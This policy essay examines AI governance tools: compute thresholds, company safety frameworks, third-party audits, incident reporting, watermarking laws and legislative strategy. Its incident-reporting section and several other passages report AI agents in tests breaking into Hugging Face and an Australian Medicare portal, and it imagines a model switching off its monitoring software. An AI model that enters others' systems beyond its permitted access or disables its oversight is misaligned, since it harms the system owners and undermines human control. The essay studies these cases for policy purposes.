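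A developer could also try to hide its training by splitting it among many small groups of chips in different places. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large clusters that somebody monitors and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and better efficiency threatens the second. Hidden training matters more for a future treaty that restricts training than for California's law, which covers companies that mostly announce their models.

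Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Whether she is right depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed threshold can't permanently identify every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon, because that ability takes less computation every year. But it can still identify the companies most likely to reach a new danger first, since they tend to use the most computation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out training runs that large, once or twice a year each, so a threshold spares everyone else.

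Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that legislators use training computation, if they use it at all, as an easy-to-apply initial filter for finding companies that may need more scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise the threshold quickly and use capability tests to set it. This would be a reasonable compromise, but California's law gives officials no way to scrutinize a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and unlike the European Commission, they cannot change the threshold themselves. The threshold has thus become less useful mainly because the technology changed, and the drafting of California's law made the problem worse there.

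### Safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a safety framework as a set of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of risk, its protections must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company should pause. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that helps more than one in ten untrained volunteers complete a key step in making a pathogen, unless its filters stop 99 percent of requests for such help. Outsiders could check whether the company had kept that promise, but not whether it had kept a promise to apply "appropriate" protections to "severe" risks.

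Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. They also calculated a "peer ceiling," the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

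| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could triple the median score without inventing new practices. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because AI companies can borrow those practices from other industries. Yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audits. The low ceiling for risk analysis suggests that the science is less mature, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. On loss of control, most frameworks offered research directions instead of protections. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about seven months after the evaluation appeared.

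These scores should be read with some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the evaluators, was also lead author of the framework they used as a benchmark. The evaluators assessed whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

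S.B. 53 addresses one of their complaints, that companies have weakened some commitments without explaining why. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does much less about vagueness. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that has said only that it "may consider" a pause would be hard to fine for not pausing. The penalty could also encourage companies to promise less.

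No one seems to have published a systematic check of whether developers have complied with S.B. 53. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law produces "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. But Luskin's *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) points out that the law protects few potential whistleblowers.

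*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a more favorable view. It describes S.B. 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, notes that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation. Some of its authors worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law, so they are not neutral, but their argument offers a fair way to judge the law by whether it gives officials new information.

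California's first major case against a frontier developer relied on older law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta says the company tested a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misled the public about it (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

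### Third-party audits

An independent auditor could check what a framework leaves others to take on trust. But today developers usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation, choose the evaluator and pay for the work. Kalkar and colleagues report that some developers have also limited evaluators' access to models and demanded results very quickly.

They compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient, so securities backed by risky mortgages got the highest ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

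Illinois's law only partly prevents this from happening again. It requires auditors to be financially independent of the developer, but it probably lets the developer choose its auditor, so an auditor who owns no shares in the company may still want to be hired again the next year.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies no longer choose their own auditors. Legislators would make developers pay into a common fund, one body would decide which auditors qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign an auditor to each company and pay the fee. In similar arrangements, listed companies already pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews. But the dispute over the FDA's deadlines suggests that auditors could still have too little time, even if the fund removes the pressure to please a client.

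Auditors can lack independence even without a financial conflict of interest, because the pool of qualified people is small and many of them share friends, careers and opinions about AI with the staff they would be checking. Kalkar and colleagues would bar auditors from selling advice to the companies they assess, as Sarbanes-Oxley barred financial auditors from selling some services to their clients. That seems prudent, although Romano has doubts about the Sarbanes-Oxley ban.

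Auditors need access to evidence as much as they need money. They need the developer's records of how it built and tested a model, and sometimes access to the model's internal states. The businesses that use the model hold other evidence, such as logs and complaints. In Michigan, state auditors struggled to examine an algorithm at the unemployment agency because the agency depended on an outside contractor for the data and did not supply it completely or on time. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes over access. They would also let auditors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents.

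An audit's findings should apply only to the version and use that the auditor examined, so a yearly audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Even an independent auditor with full access needs tests that measure the right thing. Kalkar and colleagues found that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Illinois's compulsory audits have not started, so nobody knows yet whether they will catch dangers that developers miss.

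### Incident reporting and the Medicare portal

A good incident report reaches someone who can limit the damage or prevent a repeat. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, shows how many steps that takes. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from another agency, then found a way into a portal for Medicare statistics, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament.

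| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal, reads program files and settings, and creates a test file |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
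| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It spent the weeks between discovery and the email "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from June 18, the date in the United States. About 55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia.

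If the clock had started on August 12, any of the main deadlines would have produced a report sooner:

- New York's 72 hours would have ended on August 15.
- The EU Code's five days for a major cybersecurity breach would have ended on August 17.
- California's 15 days would have ended on August 27.

But the deadlines probably would not have applied. New York's law was not in force. The EU Code's category clearly covers the theft of a developer's own model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model breaking into someone else's computer. California's definition mostly depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Medicare portal held statistics. State officials had already said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the California law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

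Even a report that met California's deadline would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not run the portal. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires organizations to report some intrusions. But Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that these duties concern personal data, and in a case like Hugging Face's they fall on the victim, which can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. AI laws could have required developers to warn the owner of any system that their models enter without permission.

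A duty to monitor models during tests might have shortened the first 55 days, but a reporting deadline would not have, because these deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI has since asked California to add a monitoring duty to S.B. 53 for models that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This duty would not cover every intrusion, since a model can enter a system without reading anything confidential.

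Voluntary reporting left gaps too. On September 16, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI published six incident reports and a plan for disclosing misbehavior by its models. None of the reports seemed to concern the portal. The plan put cases involving other organizations on a "Slow Track," partly because announcing an open flaw can help attackers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested that claim, and the number includes incidents that were not successful attacks.

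Australia's government also lost time. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. After seeing the message, staff took four days to confirm the flaw and close the portal, and ministers outside the responsible department heard nothing for nine days. But the report worked as researchers intended once the right people had read it, because the agency closed a hole that other intruders could have used for almost three months.

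### Watermarking rules

The problems with incident reporting come mostly from definitions. Laws on watermarking, which embeds a detectable pattern in AI-generated text, images or sound, have a harder problem, since some require things that current techniques can't do. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compared what the laws require with what the techniques can do. They collected 43 American and EU bills and laws on labeling AI content from January 2022 to early January 2025, seven of which had been enacted, and coded the requirements of each.

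California's S.B. 942, one of the seven, requires companies to put a hidden label in content their systems generate. The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible." It must also identify the tool and the time of creation, and the company must give the public a way to detect it. Each violation can cost the company $5,000.

A hidden watermark may not have room for the date, the time and the name of the tool. The limit is tightest in text, where current methods can typically carry only a few bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 possibilities, and recording the day of the year alone takes nine bits. A company could put the information in the file's metadata instead, which has room for it, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata.

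Permanence is also a matter of degree. Some image watermarks might survive cropping but not compression, while others do the reverse, so they can't simply be ranked by strength. A watermark that nobody could ever remove would have to spoil the picture. Seven of the bills would have prohibited any removal of labels. Since ordinary image compression can remove a watermark, these bills could have penalized people who didn't know it was there. They could also have penalized researchers who remove watermarks to find their weaknesses.

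Some bills required a label on every output, which is impossible when a request leaves no room for variation. If someone asks a chatbot for the first sentence of *Moby-Dick*, there is only one correct answer, so the chatbot can't vary the wording to embed a hidden pattern.

Much of the trouble comes from drafting, because researchers already knew about these limits when legislators wrote the bills. A 2023 European Parliament briefing had warned that people can alter or remove watermarks, and can make human writing look machine-generated. The bills rarely reflected such advice. Only two of the 14 that required a hidden label mentioned how to detect it. A company could in theory have complied with the other 12 by adding a watermark that nobody could read.

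Other bills put the duty on users, as did five of the seven enacted laws. This avoids most of the technical limits, because a campaign can easily write "made with AI" on an advertisement. But the people most determined to deceive voters are the least likely to add the label, and proving that they broke the law is difficult because no method can identify unlabeled AI content with certainty.

Companies have been slow to adopt watermarks voluntarily. Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three that had deployed hidden watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. Only Amazon let the public check for them. OpenAI developed a watermark for text but did not use it. Its stated concerns included false positives and how easily people could remove the watermark, though 30 percent of surveyed users had also said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its answers.

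Fábrega and colleagues studied the wording of bills, so their work can't show whether labels reduce fraud or deception. Measuring that would require comparing what people believe and do after seeing a label with what others believe and do after seeing the same content without one.

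## What can experts prepare before the pressure comes?

Legislators wrote bills that required watermarks to do things researchers already knew they could not do. To avoid a repeat after an AI accident, experts need to have their advice in usable form before anyone asks for it. They disagree about what to prepare. The proposals range from finished bills to emergency drills, and some strategists think winning political support matters more than either.

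### Ready-made legal text

Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends writing blueprints for rules that have no chance today but might pass after an incident (Whittlestone, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*). This fits Kingdon's observation that short windows favor proposals that already exist. Drafting early would also give engineers time to test the definitions. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "structured testing." With a few more months, its drafters could have tried that wording on a dozen imagined accidents, including one in which a model escapes from a test.

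A ready draft doesn't guarantee a vote. When ten House members asked their leaders to act in September 2026, they could point to dozens of existing bipartisan AI bills, FedScoop reported, but the House went into recess anyway.

Politicians can also cut the most important parts from a draft. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expects repeated negotiation to remove much of the detail from any AI law that Congress passes after the midterms. He thinks negotiators will drop a clever provision on frontier models as soon as it conflicts with something voters care about more. Proposals for outside audits failed twice in California, much as he would predict, but Illinois later adopted the idea. Preparing a draft seems to help a safeguard more over several attempts to pass it than in any single negotiation.

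Drafters could prepare for negotiations by writing their own weaker version of each safeguard. If a negotiator needs a concession on audits, a later start date would keep the duty in place, whereas California's disclosure rule preserved very little of it.

Leicht proposes building safeguards for frontier AI into popular bills. A child safety bill, for example, could require tests for deception and flattery instead of checks on users' ages. Those tests would also be useful for more dangerous models, and negotiators could not remove them without removing the core of the bill. Whittlestone favors similar combinations, but only if the proposal genuinely serves the other goal. A safeguard included in a bill can also fail with it. Leicht had criticized European safety advocates for tying their cause to unpopular parts of the AI Act.

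### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues would start with rules whose main purpose is to produce information. Their 15 goals do not depend on which AI risks turn out to be serious, so legislators can adopt them while experts still disagree about that. The table shows which of seven jurisdictions had met each goal by February 2025, not counting measures that governments had only proposed.

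| Goal | Met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute that studies AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | None |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| Basic facts about a model and its intended uses | EU | China, South Korea |
| Developer's own risk assessment | EU, South Korea | China |
| Independent risk assessment | None | China, EU, South Korea |
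| Plan to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Description of security measures | EU | China |
| Record of computing resources | None | EU |
| Record of any shutdown procedures | None | EU |
| Access to these documents for officials and, in redacted form, the public | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare developers' documents | None | None |
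| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Whistleblower protection | China, EU | None |
| Incident reporting | EU | None |

Of the 15 goals, the EU fully met nine and partly met five. China and South Korea fully met three each. Among these goals, Canada, the UK and the US had only a research institute. Brazil had enacted none, though a pending bill covered six at least in part. The scores describe laws as written, including EU duties that did not yet apply, and Casper and colleagues considered only federal measures for the United States.

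They expect compulsory documents to change how companies behave as well as what officials know. Suppose a developer's risk assessment finds that a model sometimes switches off its monitoring software. If the law requires the company to keep that assessment, a court can later see that managers knew about the fault and compare their response with that of other developers, which gives managers a strong reason to fix it. Without such a law, they may prefer that nobody writes the warning down, because it could be used against the company in court. Ford lost a 1981 California case about fires in its Pinto car partly because of its internal documents.

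Casper and colleagues also argue that mistakes in such rules do little harm. If legislators set a registration threshold too low, for example, some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

An evidence rule can also fail by collecting the wrong evidence, which is harder to notice. California's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and the safety frameworks the state requires mostly record what companies intend to do. Even good documents are of little use to an agency without engineers who can read them. Officials would learn even less without a rule, so these problems are reasons to define incidents carefully and pay for technical staff rather than to wait.

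### Passing a law before the accident

Some people who take catastrophic AI risks seriously still oppose the bills meant to reduce them. Peter Salib, a law professor who is skeptical of most AI regulation, calls this a systematic error in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), a commentary republished by the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that when a careful bill fails, the likely result is a worse law or none. He wrote it in June 2025, when New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature.

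He was answering three writers he respects: Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball. As he summarizes it, Frazier had four objections to the RAISE Act:

- Its penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- New York's attorney general would have limited resources and might use them badly.
- Terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous.
- There might be too few independent auditors.

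Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar points against California's S.B. 1047. They also worried that it would burden small open-source developers more than large companies, and that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the whole country. All three wanted uniform federal rules and supported a ban on state AI laws.

Salib accepted much of this criticism but pointed out that most of it would apply to any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. A vague standard can even be useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because it lets companies choose them. He thought the worry about conflicting state laws was premature, since no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk and later states could copy the first one. He also saw no prospect of a federal safety law soon.

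The disagreement depends largely on the chance of getting a better law. To take invented numbers, suppose the bill on offer would prevent 60 percent of the harm that an ideal law would prevent, and rejecting it leaves a 20 percent chance of getting the ideal law in time. Waiting is then worth 20 percent of the ideal law's benefit, a third of what the bill offers, and would be better only if the chance were above 60 percent. An opponent could object that the bill is worth less than 60 percent if it would slow useful research or use up the political will for a better law.

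Eighteen months later, the evidence partly supports Salib's prediction. Congress had still passed no frontier safety law. Zhang and colleagues found that New York's final act has nearly the same text as California's, so one state did largely copy another. But the veto of S.B. 1047 does not fit his prediction neatly. California passed a narrower law a year later. People who wanted a ban on risky releases would call that law worse, but someone who shared Ball and Rozenshtein's objections could reasonably prefer its clearer duties.

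### Political support

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, doubts for political reasons that early legislation is wise. In December 2024 Leicht argued that the policy window that opened with ChatGPT was too small for what safety advocates tried to do with it. A law against future dangers imposes burdens immediately, while hardly anyone notices an accident it prevents. To win support for such a law, advocates need vivid scenarios, and politicians tend to remember the scenario and forget the caveats. Leicht says this happened with warnings about AI-designed pathogens. Some officials came to see the danger as more urgent than later evidence suggested, and the advocates lost credibility. The fight over S.B. 1047 also left behind an organized opposition that knew which arguments worked.

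Leicht would have used that first window to build and protect government testing institutes, which provoke less resistance than binding rules and gain expertise that officials will trust later. The American institute is mixed evidence for his strategy. It survived Trump's return to office but still depends on companies' consent.

In 2023, advocates relied heavily on expert briefings. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, explains that these worked well at first because politicians knew how little they understood about AI, so experts could combine basic information with policy advice. The biggest success was with Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who founded the country's AI safety institute and hosted an international summit after meeting leading safety advocates. Briefings became less effective later, when politicians thought they understood AI and their aides could easily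 look up which side an expert had taken on S.B. 1047.

Leicht found that the advocates had little else to rely on. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Neither American party had adopted the cause, and the proposals were too costly to pass quietly with bipartisan support.

The 2026 midterms somewhat weaken his point about voters, but his forecast of a deadlock before the election proved correct. He expects a brief opening once the new Congress meets. It may close around late 2027, when presidential candidates start building their campaigns and can gain more from a dispute over AI than from a compromise.

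An accident might come before the political conditions are right. Leicht concedes that his case for patience is weaker if dangerous abilities appear suddenly. He also warns against counting on a disaster to change minds, since the first serious one could be catastrophic.

Whittlestone says that while a government is uninterested, experts can look for measures it might want for its own reasons. A ministry that cares mainly about growth might pay for AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. Security officials have reasons to track what AI systems can do, and any government would benefit from preparing for more frequent cyberattacks on power or water systems.

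### Emergency plans and investigators

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues propose work on AI for each phase.

| Phase | Proposed work |
|---|---|
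| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, plan protections for each, and agree with officials on how to share information |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while computing providers look for models that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Developers fix the fault, restrict or suspend the model, and report the incident |
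| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators find out what failed, and developers update their plans and rehearse past incidents |

Safety frameworks would be used mainly in the first two phases. Under a 2025 standard, China's security assessment of public AI services covers 31 risks, mostly concerning content, discrimination and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues propose two more conditions for registration, a safety framework and tests for catastrophic risks.

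The main advantage of preparation is that people make difficult decisions before the emergency. A rehearsal would probably have shown, for example, that Anthropic could not apply the export controls of June 2026 to foreign users alone.

China has already responded quickly to a much smaller problem. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The country's cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

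Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emergency plans have limits. The plans work best for dangers that someone has thought to test for. Companies that test their own models may hide problems, and government tests can become rigid. Voluntary plans are also easy to abandon. Twenty companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 that included publishing a safety framework, but eight of them had not published one by December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its protections were inadequate.

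After an accident, legislators also need to know what caused it before they choose a remedy. The House members who wrote to their leaders in September complained that they could not rely on developers' "self-selected public reporting." One alternative is an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has less reason to defend existing rules.

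An investigator of AI incidents would face two conflicting proposals. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that blame nobody, because engineers are then more likely to admit mistakes. Casper and colleagues want companies to fear what their documents will reveal in court. American aviation law partly reconciles these aims by keeping the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages but letting plaintiffs gather the underlying facts themselves. A law on AI incidents could make the same distinction.

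Congress took a smaller step on November 19, 2026, when three representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to bring together developers, technical experts and officials after a serious incident to brief members and suggest responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), a press release from Representative George Whitesides' office. Lau and colleagues add that the caucus will also use its members' contacts in the intelligence agencies.

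Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that, apart from the three co-chairs, seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulation. The members also disagree about policy. They include the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a sponsor of the proposed ban on superintelligence, and Zoe Lofgren, who signed a letter against S.B. 1047 in 2024.

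The caucus could make it easier to consult experts quickly, because its staff would already know whom to call. But a caucus is an informal group and can't force a company to hand over evidence, so its briefings will depend on what developers choose to tell it. If independent researchers don't attend to challenge the developers, the caucus could become another way for developers to get private access to lawmakers.

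### When AI companies ask for regulation

Several AI companies now ask for binding rules, so experts may be tempted to treat them as allies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements on September 9, 2026 (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted common tests, independent assessments, better cybersecurity and incident reports. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and would not restrict open models, which anyone can download and run. Lehane argued that the rules would make AI companies less powerful, because the companies currently set most of their own safety rules.

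In a post four days later, David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to serve themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), which supports his view, reprints the post. Sacks wrote that the two companies had a "duopoly" on the most advanced models and could slow down whenever they liked, without antitrust exemptions or a new approval process. He has a point, since no law prevents a company from pausing its own work. But a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise in February.

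Other critics fear that the companies want too little regulation. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) compares them with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who in 2022 supported regulation by an overworked, underfunded agency instead of a more aggressive one. OpenAI wants the main regulator to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing institute. The commentary argues that the center is unlikely to be independent, because virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium run by its parent agency. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that existing laws on matters such as product liability already apply to AI companies. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI will test part of that claim.

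A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held," but that their business is vulnerable to cheaper rivals (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Both leading companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its statement (The Standard, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*).

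Experts can usefully ask whom each provision would burden. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1 percent of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion only 0.01 percent. Exempting small developers, as Lehane proposes, removes much of the larger company's advantage, but it does less for medium-sized rivals that are too large to be exempt.

Open models pose a harder problem. Lehane wants duties to depend on a model's capabilities but to cover only a few rich laboratories. Mozilla, a nonprofit that supports open software, estimated in September that open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. If legislators set a fixed capability threshold at the current frontier, open models could cross it within months. Their developers could still publish test results and hire auditors, but they could not monitor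 or switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators who want to allow powerful open models would therefore have to write the monitoring and shutdown duties differently. Those who consider such models too dangerous should say so and defend a restriction.

Experts can also learn from what a company gives up when it supports a bill. OpenAI's September statement endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. But the legislature had already passed all four, and Governor Newsom signed two the same day. Lehane urged Congress to act before the end of the year but did not endorse any particular federal bill.

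His support for a duty to notify is more persuasive. He wants developers to promptly tell an organization if their model gets past the organization's security and significantly accesses or damages its systems or confidential information. He proposed this around the time OpenAI belatedly told Australia about the Medicare intrusion, so the duty could have applied to his own company.
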